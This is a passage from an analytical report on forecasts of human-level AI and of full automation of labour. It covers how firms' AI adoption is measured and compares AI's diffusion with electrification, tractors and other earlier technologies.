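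The HLMI group had no such reminder, and their answers suggest they did not take "every task" literally. Respondents to one of the narrower questions thought AI would need 27 years to solve long-standing mathematical problems such as the Millennium Prize problems. The forecast for HLMI was only 24 years, even though HLMI should include the work of mathematicians. So the HLMI date may be too early, given what these researchers believed about particular tasks.

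Another difference is that only the HLMI group had to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption". This would explain most of the gap only if respondents thought a war or other disaster was likely to set science back by decades.

The researchers surveyed do not seem to have regarded manual work as the main obstacle to automation, although it is a more natural explanation for the difference between their forecasts for tasks and occupations. From testing the questions, Grace and colleagues thought that people might imagine physical manipulation when they think about occupations but not when they think about tasks. But the jobs that respondents named as the last to be automated were most often in computing and mathematics (91 answers), followed by science (77) and healthcare (56). Management and the arts were also in the top five. Respondents expected it to take 17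 years before AI could wire a new house and 22 before it could prove theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal, although wiring one house is much less than an electrician's whole job.

The last possibility is that respondents ignored the instruction and dated the adoption of AI in every occupation, and some probably did. If most had, the gap would be their estimate of the deployment lag, but the gap has changed too erratically for that. It grew by 29 years between 2016 and 2022, then shrank by 35 years in little more than a year. Nothing happened to the speed at which firms adopt technology that could justify either change.

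The ratio of the times until the two dates has been steadier. In each of the last three rounds, FAOL was about four times as far away as HLMI. A fixed delay for adoption would not produce this pattern, but asking about the same distant event in two ways might. Three rounds are too few to prove that explanation, and in 2016 the ratio was below three.

The evidence therefore favours the wording and order of the questions as an explanation over physical work or adoption. The 2025 journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) no longer mentions physical work or adoption as explanations, though it still does not settle on another. A future survey could test the effect of question order by asking some respondents about FAOL without giving them the list of jobs first.

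Grace and colleagues also made a third estimate without using either term. They asked researchers how much of the progress towards human-level performance in their own area had happened since they started working in it, then extrapolated from the answers. The median result was 19 years, far closer to the HLMI estimate than to the FAOL one.

None of these dates is a very reliable technological forecast. The estimate for publishable theorems implied a date of about 2045, but Astra's disproof of Erdős problem 74 may already have met that standard in 2026.

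### RAND's description of FAOL

Sarma and colleagues write in their summary that full automation of labor (FAOL) "requires not just capability but also economic deployment". But the survey does not require deployment. It instructs respondents to think of feasibility and defines full automation as the point when machines "could be built". Sarma and colleagues say they corrected conflated concepts in the machine-written drafts of their report, but they seem to have missed this conflation.

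The HLMI and FAOL questions are both about RAND's first stage, and Grace and colleagues did not ask either group how long deployment would take. The 69-year gap between the answers is therefore a puzzle about survey questions. If readers mistake HLMI for the capability and FAOL for its deployment, the gap looks like strong evidence that diffusion is slow, because AI researchers would seem to expect the world to take 69 years to make full use of what laboratories invent.

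### Whether AGI can be recognised only in retrospect

Narayanan and Kapoor would not be surprised that the definitions are in such a mess. They argue that AGI is not a milestone at all, and that the number of competing definitions is a symptom of this. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. AGI matters because of the effects that people expect it to have.
2. Its definition nevertheless has to refer to properties of the AI system itself.
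3. The link between a system's properties and its effects is loose, and depends greatly on how people design the environment in which the system operates.
4. So when a developer releases a system, nobody can yet know whether it will have transformative effects, and the judgement that it is AGI is meaningful only in retrospect.

The first premise seems to describe correctly why governments and investors care. In support of the third, Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a more competent version of OpenAI's o3 that can always find the right web page and download and run any code it needs. Asked to play chess, it would download a chess engine and beat everyone. Such a system might satisfy several definitions of AGI, but it still could not learn a new skill from experience without further training, and they expect it would fail badly at many real tasks. Even with a better system, firms would still need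 time to build products, retrain staff and reorganise.

They conclude that a company's announcement of AGI would not be "actionable", meaning that it would give businesses, governments and safety researchers no reason to do anything differently the next day. They also warn that AI companies have strong financial incentives to make one.

Researchers do not agree on whether AGI already exists. In October 2026, the news outlet Cybernews ran a small online poll of 103 people who had published on AI, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026). The poll defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks for which it was not trained. This definition has no requirement about sales or effects. Under it, 22.3% thought AGI already existed, another 24.3% expected it within two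 years, and 3.9% thought it impossible.

However, the conclusion does not follow from the premises as they stand. They show that nobody can tell at release whether AGI will matter. Whether a system is AGI is a separate question, because the second premise defines AGI by the system's properties, which people can test for. Similarly, a clinical trial can show that a vaccine prevents infection before anyone knows whether enough people will take it to end an epidemic.

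The argument is much stronger against definitions that include a technology's effects. Nobody could have certified the steam engine as "transformative" in the year it was invented, and the same would be true of transformative AI as Karnofsky defines it.

The third premise also depends on how demanding the definition is. In Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal*, the researcher Ajeya Cotra argues that people who expect AGI within a year or two tend to mean a milder version, which exaggerates the time they expect between AGI and radical superintelligence. A system that counts as AGI because it can handle most office tasks might well have modest effects for years. Cotra asks readers to imagine instead that in 2028 AI can automate *all* the intellectual work of scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries, materials and robotics. Even on what she calls a slow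 view, the world would then become unrecognisable within years.

Sceptics can reply that this assumes the conclusion, since they expect such a system to speed up research only modestly, or just to keep it going at its old pace. Cotra agrees that this is the real disagreement. She also finds "AGI" and "superintelligence" too vague to measure anything with, and prefers to ask how many years of progress, at the old human pace, physical technology would make in each calendar year. She therefore accepts part of the case against AGI as a milestone, but rejects the idea that its arrival would change little.

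### The case for dating capability alone

A forecaster can add an estimated lag to a capability date, but nobody can recover the capability date from a forecast that already includes the lag. If the two LEAP panellists who both answered 2050 had to give separate dates for the technology, its release and its acceptance, they would reveal their disagreement. Each date also requires different evidence. Benchmark trends are relevant to when a capability will arrive, but they have little to do with how quickly hospitals will buy it or how long a panel of experts will argue.

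A capability date does give some people a reason to act. Sarma and colleagues recommend that policymakers use different evidence for different kinds of decisions. Policymakers should base safety and security measures on new capabilities, once somebody has checked whether those capabilities change existing risks, but they can wait for observed effects on jobs and productivity before helping workers. For example, an official who screens orders for dangerous DNA needs to know when a system can design a pathogen, while one who retrains bookkeepers can use employment figures.

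A date for AGI as a whole may still be too vague for either official, even if the definition leaves out deployment. The Cybernews poll suggests that experts could disagree for years about whether the date has passed. HLMI's threshold, by contrast, is so demanding that machines may reach it too late for it to be useful as a warning. A commenter on AI Impacts' announcement of the 2023 results objected that AI could kill everyone before anybody observed HLMI or FAOL. Whether or not that is plausible, HLMI requires machines to beat people at every task, so a system that could automate most AI research wouldn't qualify if it couldn't wire a house.

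## What counts as deployment, and how it is measured

Dating RAND's second stage, operational deployment, requires some measure of use. People call at least four different quantities "adoption":

- how many people have tried a tool
- how many firms report any use of it
- the share of tasks or working hours in which people use it
- the share of work that people hand over to it without reviewing the result

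Every employee at a firm might have tried a chatbot while the firm hands no work over to AI. Forecasts about AI replacing labour depend mostly on how much work people hand over, but the best-known statistics measure how many people or firms use AI at all.

### Adoption rates in September 2026

ChatGPT had about 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, roughly one in seven people in the world. That total includes people who used it only for minor tasks, such as finding a recipe.

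The figures for firms come from surveys and payment data. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* tabulates the US Census Bureau's fortnightly survey of businesses with employees, and Willison (2026) breaks down the same survey by firm size in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) uses payment data from Ramp, a corporate card provider. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports on a survey of 2,473 alumni of a Goldman Sachs programme for small businesses. The consulting firm McKinsey's August survey, *The state of AI in 2026*, asked about AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks.

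| Source | Firms covered | What they do | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Tribune | Small firms from Goldman Sachs' programme | Use AI | 86% |
| FRED Blog | US businesses, in Ramp's data | Pay for an AI product | Over 50% |
| Willison | US firms with at least 250 employees | Used AI in the last two weeks | 40.7% |
| McKinsey | Firms with revenue above $1 billion | Are scaling AI agents | 40% |
| Kent Applied | All US businesses with employees | Used AI in the last two weeks | 23.8% |
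| The Tribune | Small firms from Goldman Sachs' programme | Have fully integrated AI into core operations | 15% |

All of these figures could be accurate. Owners who join a Goldman Sachs programme are probably keener on new tools than most owners, and Ramp sees only its own customers' spending. The two figures of about 40% are close by coincidence, because a firm can count as a user in the Census survey without having any agents.

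Measured adoption depends on how strict the question is, even when the firms are the same. PYMNTS's *New Data Shows Small Businesses Use AI to Grow Without Hiring* describes a survey of small businesses in which 88% had used AI at some point, 74% used it at least occasionally and 44% used it frequently.

### The Census Bureau's changing question

The Census Bureau sends its survey to about 200,000 businesses every two weeks, and each business answers once every twelve weeks. From September 2023 to October 2025, the Bureau asked businesses whether they had used AI "in producing goods or services" in the last two weeks. In November 2025 it changed the wording to "in any of its business functions", and the measured rate of AI use rose from about 10% to 17%.

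The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) uses European data to explain the jump. Only about 21% of EU firms that use AI use it in production, while 35% use it in marketing and sales. An American firm that used AI only to write advertisements could truthfully have answered no in October and yes in November.

A chart that joins the two series therefore shows a boom that didn't happen. People also misread the old series on its own. Willison recalls a September 2025 chart by the investment firm Apollo that seemed to show large companies starting to give up AI. At the time, about 12% of firms with 250 or more employees answered yes. Under the new wording, the figure was around 30% by February 2026 and rose to 40.7% in October.

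The break also affects the dates of milestones. If forecasters had agreed that deployment starts when a tenth of firms use AI, it would have started in late 2025 under the old question. It would have started earlier under the new one, but nobody knows how much earlier because the Bureau was not asking that question then.

On 19 October 2026 the Bureau changed the wording again to comply with an executive order, and it now asks firms about their use of "Super Intelligence or SI". The change seems to have had little effect on the rate, which was 24.6% in the last survey before it and 24.2% and 25.0% in the next two.

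A bigger puzzle is that 35% to 40% of American workers say they use AI on the job, while the old question found it in only 5% to 7% of firms. The new question closes only part of this gap, though Bick and his colleagues call it "mostly illusory". They scaled up the American figure for early 2025 by the European ratio between the two kinds of use and got 34%, twice what the new question found. They suspect that firms report more use when a survey lists specific technologies, as the European one does.

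Firm counts also treat a shop with three employees like a bank with thousands. Bonney and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, found that 18% of firms used AI in the winter of 2025–26, but weighting firms by employment raised this to 32%. In firms with 41% of employment, at least some workers used AI in their tasks. Even that looks low. If 35% to 40% of all workers use AI and they all work in those firms, nearly everybody there must be a user. More likely, some of the managers who fill in the survey don't know what their staff do. (Surveys of workers may also include public employees, whom the business survey leaves out.)

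Firms have been good at predicting the AI use they later report. At the beginning of 2025, about 9% planned to use AI within six months, and the Federal Reserve (2026) found that adoption at the end of June was in line with this. In Bonney and colleagues' survey, 22% of firms expected to be using AI within six months, and the rate in July 2026 was just under that. So the survey seems a decent guide to how reported adoption will change over the next six months, even if one doubts the level it reports.

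### A faster start than the personal computer

Bick, Blandin and Deming have also compared generative AI with the personal computer and the internet. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) cites this comparison to support its statement that the internet took around five years to reach the adoption rates that AI reached in two. The personal computer spread even more slowly, taking about 20 years from the first mass-market model in 1981 to reach most American homes.

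These comparisons count users. A household in 1981 had to buy an expensive machine and learn to operate it, while a chatbot runs on devices people already own and needs only ordinary typing. This makes chatbots easy to start using, but it doesn't mean AI will take over tasks faster than computers did.

### Exposure and observed use

Economists who study tasks often begin with *exposure*, the share of a job's tasks that AI could in principle do or speed up. In *AI and jobs*, del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) review these measures and object that they assess only feasibility and ignore the economic, legal, ethical and social factors that determine the likelihood and speed of adoption.

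Similar measures have misled people before. The Anthropic economists Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory point out that a prominent study of offshoring classed about a quarter of American jobs as vulnerable, but most of those jobs still had healthy employment growth a decade later. In *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026), they propose an alternative called observed exposure, which combines the theoretical ratings with data on what people actually do with Claude and gives extra weight to automated uses.

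Language models could theoretically speed up 94% of computer and mathematical tasks, but the observed figure is 33%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new study shows AI is nowhere near its theoretical job disruption*.

Claude users' estimates of the share of their work that AI can already do entirely on its own generally fall between observed and theoretical exposure. This finding comes from Anthropic's June report on Claude's use (Anthropic, 2026), which linked survey answers from about 9,700 users to their activity. People with at least 15 years' experience gave a share about 10 percentage points lower than people in their first year of work, often because they thought AI lacked judgement or knowledge of the context. Over a third of respondents expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their tasks within a year.

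### The Anthropic Economic Index

The usage data come from the Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports that began in February 2025. For the March 2026 edition, Anthropic (2026) sampled 1 million conversations from its chat product and its API, the interface through which other companies build Claude into their software. An automated system matches each conversation to a task in O*NET, a database of what American occupations involve, so that researchers can study the totals without reading the transcripts. Since the June edition, Anthropic has sampled conversations daily instead of for one week, and it also labels what each one produces.

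The system also records how people work with Claude. "Automation" covers conversations in which someone delegates a whole task, or asks Claude to do a task and then gives feedback. "Augmentation" covers learning, working on something with Claude, and asking Claude to check one's work. The labels can mislead, because someone who asks for an email and reads it carefully before sending it still counts under automation.

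Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025) reported that 43% of conversations in the first edition were automated. By August 2025 the figure was 49%, and Appel and colleagues observed that automation had overtaken augmentation for the first time. But they had used a newer Claude model to classify the conversations. When they reran the data with its predecessor, the figure was 45%, so much of the apparent rise may come from the change of classifier. In Anthropic's January 2026 edition, augmentation was back to just over half of chat conversations, and it rose slightly again in February.

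People may still be delegating more even if chat data doesn't show it, because coding has been shifting from the chat window to Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software. In the June edition, Claude had more autonomy in Claude Code than in chat for 26 of the 31 kinds of output compared. For blog posts and articles, the median chat took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session had a single human prompt.

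Use has also spread to more kinds of task. The ten most common tasks made up 24% of chat conversations in November 2025 and 19% in February 2026. About 49% of jobs have had at least a quarter of their tasks appear in the data. A task can appear even if very few people in the occupation use Claude for it, so this figure doesn't measure how much of the work in those jobs Claude does.

One company's logs also omit everyone who uses a competitor's product or no AI at all, so a task's share of Claude conversations doesn't measure its share of the economy's work. About 35% of the conversations are personal on weekdays, and almost half are at weekends. The logs also record the task but not the person's job. Managers made up 23% of the survey's respondents, but management tasks accounted for only 4% of sessions, presumably because managers use Claude for other things.

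Session counts can also be a poor measure of how people spend their working time. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026) reports on a study of scientists in which data analysis accounted for 33.7% of Claude sessions but only an estimated 27.6% of researchers' working time. The logs also end with the conversation, so they don't record whether a user spent the next hour correcting the answer or threw it away.

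### Work handed over without review

The best figures on handing work over to AI come from Anthropic, which is very unlike a typical workplace. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes how Anthropic rates its AI research on a scale from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human in the loop). At AL4, Claude does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. In August 2026, 26% of the work was at AL4, up from less than 1% in February, and none was at AL5.

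At AL4, people can supervise agents without reading everything they produce. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) calculate in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read all their agents' output. Employees have responded by building tools to monitor the agents. In the company's safety monitoring, one automated system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and people look at about 50 of the most serious.

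In most firms, AI does much less. Bonney and colleagues found that 66% of firms using AI use it only to augment people's tasks, and 57% use it in three or fewer business functions. These figures don't measure how often somebody checks the result. Many owners may not know how often this happens, since 74% of the AI users in the Goldman Sachs survey had no formal policy on how employees use it.

### The S-shaped curve

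Forecasters often assume that use follows an S-shaped curve, slow at first, fastest in the middle and slow again near a ceiling. Chen (2026), in *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand*, uses the standard logistic version for the share of feasible tasks that firms actually automate:

d(t) = D / (1 + exp(−k(t − t0)))

Here D is the ceiling, k is the speed and t0 is the midpoint, when the share reaches half of D. Chen sets D at 0.80. If 60% of all tasks are feasible in the long run, the middle of Chen's range, firms eventually automate 48% of tasks. (The paper is a stress test of what rapid adoption might do to the economy, and Chen does not present it as a forecast.)

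The time needed to climb from 10% to 90% of the ceiling depends only on k. The exponential term equals 9 at 10% of the ceiling, which the curve reaches (ln 9)/k years before the midpoint. It equals 1/9 at 90%, which the curve reaches (ln 9)/k years after the midpoint. The climb therefore takes 2(ln 9)/k, or about 4.4/k, years. That is about 11 years if k is 0.4 and five and a half if k is 0.8.

Early data are a poor guide to D and k because the proportional growth rate at any moment is k(1 − d/D). The same growth could come from a fast curve close to a low ceiling or from a slower curve far below a high one. The Census figures can illustrate this, although they count firms and not tasks. The rate rose from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026, and all three of these curves pass through both points:

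| Assumed ceiling D | Speed k | Years from 10% to 90% of ceiling | Reaches 90% of ceiling | Predicted rate, October 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.37 | 3.2 | Spring 2027 | 28% |
| 50% | 0.69 | 6.4 | Start of 2030 | 33% |
| 90% | 0.52 | 8.5 | Late 2032 | 35% |

Between the two dates, the three curves always differ by less than one percentage point, while the survey result sometimes changes by more than that in two weeks. The actual rate in mid-April was 19.8%, slightly below all three curves, which if anything suggests a high ceiling. Even after another year of data, it would be hard to tell a ceiling of 50% from one of 90%.

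The ceiling on adoption may also rise. In Chen's model, the share of all tasks that firms automate is d(t) multiplied by the share that is feasible at the time, and the feasible share grows as AI improves. If adoption levelled off, that might only mean firms had found most of the worthwhile uses for current systems, and a better system could raise adoption again.

### Capability overhang

*Capability overhang* is the gap between what existing systems can do and what people use them for. AI companies, including OpenAI, use the term to argue that customers and governments could get much more out of current products. Safety researchers also use it for abilities that a model has but nobody has yet discovered. For example, changing two settings almost tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3.

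The gap between 94% theoretical exposure and 33% observed exposure is weak evidence for the size of an overhang. The 94% overstates capability because it counts any task a language model could speed up, and speeding up a task is much easier than doing it reliably for less than a worker's wage. On the Remote Labor Index, Claude Fable 5 did acceptable work on fewer than one freelance project in six. The 33% understates use because it leaves out everything people do with other companies' models and gives less weight to augmentation.

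Comparisons that hold the model constant are more informative. Among conversations with Claude Sonnet, people gave the model 0.26 points more autonomy, on a five-point scale, in Claude Code than in chat. In the March edition, people who had joined at least six months earlier were about 5 percentage points more likely to have a successful conversation than newer users, and 3 to 4 points more likely after Anthropic adjusted for differences in their tasks. If practice explains this gap, newer users could get more out of the models they already have. But people who had poor results may have left before six months, and Claude judged which conversations succeeded. So some overhang probably exists, but these results give no reason to think it is as large as the exposure figures imply.

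Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that Anthropic's agents spend around 80% of their session time waiting for human input. This could be called overhang, since the agents could do more if people had time to direct them. But if the work is usable only after someone has directed and checked it, some of this apparently unused capability would fail the test of doing the work for less than a wage.

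## How long earlier technologies took to spread

Nobody can yet observe how long AI will take to spread, so most estimates of the deployment lag rely on earlier technologies. AI is usually compared with *general-purpose technologies* such as electricity and the computer, which keep improving, have uses in many industries and lead to other inventions that depend on them. Economists most often cite the electrification of American factories, largely because of the economic historian Paul David's work.

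### Electric motors in American factories

A steam-powered factory usually had one large engine that turned long shafts, and belts carried the power from the shafts to the machines. History News Network describes factories stacked on many floors around the engine, with every belt running at the same speed. An owner who replaced the engine with one large electric motor might save some fuel, but he still had the same shafts, belts and building, so the work moved through the factory as before.

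The next arrangement was group drive, in which several motors each turned a shorter shaft for a group of related machines. Owners often added the motors to the equipment they already had. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, explain that the larger gains came from unit drive, in which every machine has its own motor. Factories no longer needed heavy overhead shafts, so owners could put up lighter, single-storey buildings. They could also place machines in the order of the work, which moved materials faster and with less backtracking, and alter one department without shutting down the rest of the plant.

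New York and London had electric power stations by 1881. But according to *The Dynamo and the Computer* (David, 1990), electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899 and took roughly two more decades to reach 50%. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) puts the share at about 78% in 1929, 45 years after a factory first used an electric motor.

Productivity growth took almost as long to speed up. Total factor productivity in American manufacturing (output per unit of labour and capital combined) grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929. That surge began 38 years after the first generating stations. David and Wright found that growth accelerated in 13 of 14 groups of industries, which points to a common cause rather than a few lucky inventions.

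Much of the delay was sensible, because an owner with a sound multi-storey factory would have lost money by replacing it early. David and Wright consider this the main reason for slow adoption before the 1920s. Electrification also gained little momentum until about 1914 to 1917, when regional utilities' rates fell substantially in real terms.

The length of the lag therefore depends on how the capability is defined. Electric motors could turn machines in the 1880s. But if the capability means powering a whole factory more cheaply than steam, it may not have arrived in most places until the mid-1910s, and the productivity surge followed within about five years. David and Wright would probably think this definition understates the factory owners' part in the delay, since they warn against blaming all of it on the supply of electricity.

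David and Wright attribute the size of the surge to the combination of electric power and high wages. Before 1914, more than a million European immigrants arrived in the United States each year. The war stopped this, and Congress then passed laws that kept the numbers down. After 1920, hourly industrial wages were 50% to 70% higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier, which gave employers more reason to save labour and keep experienced workers. If David and Wright are right, a forecaster who uses the 1920s as a model for AI would need to ask what else has to happen at the same time.

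### Tractors and horses

Wages are also central to a rival explanation of slow adoption. In *Frictionless Technology Diffusion*, the economists Rodolfo Manuelli and Ananth Seshadri study the tractor, which spread slowly through American farming between 1910 and 1960. Their simple model reproduces this pace even though it assumes that farmers are well informed and always choose the cheaper method. Early tractors were poor, and manufacturers kept improving them for decades. More importantly, working with horses took a lot of labour, which didn't matter much until wages rose.

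In an invented example, a tractor costs a farmer $300 a year more than a team of horses but saves 100 days of labour. At a wage of $2 a day, the farmer would lose $100 a year by switching. At $4 a day, he would gain $100. He would also gain $100 if the wage stayed at $2 but a better tractor saved 200 days. A farmer who waits 20 years for one of these changes has made no mistake, though he looks slow to a historian who starts counting from the first tractor.

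The model shows that the tractor's history can be explained without friction, but it doesn't rule friction out. It also covers only one machine in one country, and farmers can replace a horse with a tractor without redesigning the farm as thoroughly as owners redesigned their factories.

If AI adoption is slow because today's systems are not good enough, a much better system could spread quickly, and lags measured from the first impressive demonstration would be misleadingly long. If it is slow because firms need years to reorganise, a better system will face much of the same delay. Claude Fable 5 failed most of the projects on the Remote Labor Index, which is enough to explain why clients still hire freelancers. A better test of whether reorganisation causes the delay would be a task that AI already does reliably and for less than a worker's wage, but that most firms still give to people.

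### Adoption lags in 166 countries

*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2008) examined how many years passed between the invention of a technology and its adoption in each country. The study covered 166 countries between 1820 and 2003 and 15 technologies, including ships, railways, telephones, electricity, cars, personal computers and the internet.

Records of who first used a technology are scarce, so Comin and Hobijn inferred the dates from how much of it each country used, such as its tonnage of steamships or its number of cars. In their model, use grows quickly just after a technology arrives, because each new version adds a lot to the few already there, and then the growth slows. Leaving out the adjustments for national income, the relationship is roughly:

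log of use = country's level + b × t + c × ln(t − T)

Here t is the current year, T is the year of adoption, b is a steady trend and c is the size of the early burst. The last term grows at a rate of c/(t − T) a year, so it grows four times as fast five years after adoption as 20 years after. A country whose curve is still flattening sharply must have adopted the technology recently. For merchant steam and motor ships, this method gives adoption dates of 1813 for the United States, 1868 for Argentina, 1901 for Japan and 1959 for Nigeria. The first American patent for a steamboat design dates from 1788, so the American lag was 25 years.

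The method often fails. For almost a third of the 1,278 pairs of country and technology with enough data, it dated adoption to more than ten years before the invention. Comin and Hobijn dropped these and some imprecise estimates, leaving 836 pairs with an average lag of 47 years and a median of 35. The published version, Comin and Hobijn (2010), gives an average of 45. On average, the lag was 4.3 years shorter for each decade later that a technology was invented.

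The average is the time until a technology arrives in a typical country, not the time it takes to become widely used. Late arrivals in poor countries raise it. The United States and Britain adopted new technologies much faster than the rest of the world, so the date when Nigeria adopted steamships, for example, is little help in predicting when American firms will make full use of American AI.

*How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026) extends the method to 31 technologies and finds an average lag of 41 years. Some of its results appear below.

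| Technology | Year of invention | Average adoption lag in years |
|---|---|---|
| Spindles | 1779 | 117 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 |
| Tractor | 1892 | 65 |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 |
| Electric car | 1973 | 37 |
| Personal computer | 1973 | 14 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 |

Solar power and electric cars are exceptions to the trend toward shorter lags, and the tractor study suggests why. Fink and colleagues date solar power from the first silicon cell at Bell Labs and the electric car from a General Motors prototype. Neither was close to competing on price, so engineers probably spent much of the "adoption lag" making the technologies good and cheap enough.

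The figure for 4G is so low partly because the data count everyone who lives within reach of a 4G network, whether or not they use it. Coverage of this kind is closer to the release of a chatbot than to its adoption by firms.

How much people use a technology after it arrives is a separate question. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (2022), by Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri, treats a late start and a low level of use as two different shifts in a country's curve. Fink and colleagues estimate that developing economies use technologies about 53% as intensively as advanced ones. Among technologies invented before 1990, the newer ones reached developing economies sooner, yet the gap in how intensively countries used them widened. Fast arrival did not bring equally fast deep use. (The gap has narrowed for mobile networks, but again those data measure coverage.)

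Extending the trend doesn't give a date for AI either. The personal computer's lag was 14 years, and the trend shortens lags by 4.3 years per decade, so the lag would reach zero for technologies invented in about 2006 and be negative after that. Comin and Hobijn acknowledge that the trend cannot go on forever. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) argue that disagreements about whether AI will transform society depend heavily on beliefs about how technology changed in the past. They describe how the historian Henry Adams, extrapolating from the growth of coal extraction, predicted in 1909 that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

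### The productivity J-curve

Firms may use a technology well for years before official figures show it. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. David (2000), in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, explains part of this discrepancy. When employees spend time learning a new system or redesigning their work around it, national accounts count their wages as a cost but don't count the resulting skills and procedures as assets.

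Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson later developed this idea into a model called the productivity J-curve. Measured productivity growth understates true growth while firms build these hidden assets. It overstates true growth afterward, because the assets produce output but the accounts don't count them as an input.

Suppose a firm has 100 workers who produce 100 units a year. For two years, ten of them stop their ordinary work to redesign the firm's procedures around AI. Output falls to 90 units a year, so measured productivity falls by 10%. If the new procedures are worth as much as what the ten would otherwise have produced, true productivity hasn't changed.

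In the third year all 100 go back to ordinary work and, with the new procedures, produce 115 units. Measured productivity is 28% above its low point and 15% above its starting level. But the firm invested 20 worker-years in the change. If it needs 5 units a year to recover that investment, only about 10 of the extra 15 units are a true gain in productivity. A statistician who saw only the official figures would correctly date the improvement to year 3, but would overstate its size and mistake the two years of investment for a decline.

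The J-curve therefore explains a delay in the statistics better than it explains a delay in adoption. It is also hard to test early on, because a firm that is investing heavily and a firm that has bought something useless would both be expected to have poor productivity figures. Other evidence can help tell the two apart. David cites research which found that companies with many computers also spent more on training and reorganisation, and that investors valued them at far more than their physical assets were worth.

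He doesn't think mismeasurement fully explains what happened with computers, though. Owning a personal computer could cost a business ten times its purchase price, once support and learning were included. In the 1980s personal computers also displaced dedicated word processors. They were more flexible, but they kept giving office workers new tasks, such as formatting reports and fixing files, and did little to change how groups of people worked together. A general-purpose chatbot could waste time in the same way.

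In *AI is everywhere except in the GDP numbers*, Messer (2026) expects AI to show up in productivity data in five to eight years, compared with about 15 for computers. He has spent a decade building an AI company, and some of his evidence comes from firms in its network, which are unusually willing to adopt AI.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, and how far it applies to AI

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor draw on David's history. They accept that AI methods may improve quickly, but they argue that the later steps of innovation, adoption and diffusion are limited by how fast people and institutions can change. Factory owners had to experiment to find good layouts, and to change how they hired and trained workers. They would have had to do this even with a better dynamo, so on this view faster progress in AI laboratories need not make diffusion much faster.

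How well this applies to AI depends on which part of the delay one has in mind.

| Part of the delay | Earlier technologies | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Becoming good and cheap enough | Decades for tractors and solar power | Improving much faster, but still inadequate for many jobs |
| Reaching users | Power lines, railways and shops came first | Almost immediate for anyone with a suitable device |
| Replacing old plant | Owners waited for factories to wear out | Little new plant for office work, but a lot for robots |
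| Reorganising work | New layouts, skills and management | Still necessary, though AI may help |
| Appearing in statistics | Accounts missed the investment in learning | Accounts still miss much of it |

AI differs most from earlier technologies in how little physical plant its users have to replace. If David and Wright are right that serviceable old factories were the main obstacle to electrification, then the most famous example of slow diffusion was slow for a reason that barely applies to office software. An accounting firm can use AI without replacing its building. Developers do need data centres, but one data centre can serve customers in every industry, whereas every factory owner had to rebuild his own factory. Automating manual work is different, because somebody has to manufacture, install and maintain the robots.

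Instant access to AI removes the delay that Comin and Hobijn measured, but firms still have to reorganise their work around it. A firm that gives its staff a chatbot without changing its procedures is in roughly the same position as the factory owner who replaced his steam engine with one large electric motor. Its gains may be small for now, but they are poor evidence of how much it could gain later.

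AI might also shorten the reorganisation because, unlike an electric motor, it could do some of the work. A capable system could study a firm's procedures, write the software that connects it to the firm's records and prepare training for the staff. A system that could take over an employee's existing job would also need less reorganisation. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is weakest here, because they treat the speed of the later steps as largely independent of how good the AI is.

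AI can shorten a reorganisation only so far, because part of the time is spent waiting. Suppose reorganising a firm takes five years, of which three are skilled work and two are waiting, for example to see whether the new system gets through a full tax year without a serious mistake. If AI does the skilled work ten times faster, the total falls to 2.3 years. Even faster AI would save at most another four months. To finish in less than two years, the firm would have to rely on the new system before it had been fully checked.

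The historical evidence is also limited. Fink and colleagues chose major technologies that both rich and poor countries had widely adopted, so their averages leave out technologies that never spread. David and Wright doubt that history has been long enough to contain as many separate general-purpose technologies as economists now list. Electricity and computers show that a working invention can take several decades to affect productivity, but two cases are too few to show that this is normal. Neither technology could help with the work of its own adoption, as AI might.

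## Delays inside firms: cost, reliability and reorganisation

Suppose an accountancy practice buys an AI bookkeeper that works. It first has to connect the system to its clients' bank feeds and ledgers, and decide what the system may read and what it may change. Somebody then has to check the accounts it produces, at least until the practice knows what mistakes to expect. The practice also has to change who does what, because an accountant who still goes through every entry saves hardly any time, and staff have to learn their new jobs. If the practice can now handle twice as many clients, it has to find them, or its output will stay the same and it will need fewer people.

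Large organisations have even more to do. In the newsletter post *AI anxiety*, James Pethokoukis mentions data infrastructure and compliance as well as redesign and retraining. These are the investments behind the productivity J-curve, and a firm will make them only if it expects to save more than it spends.

### When automation costs more than wages

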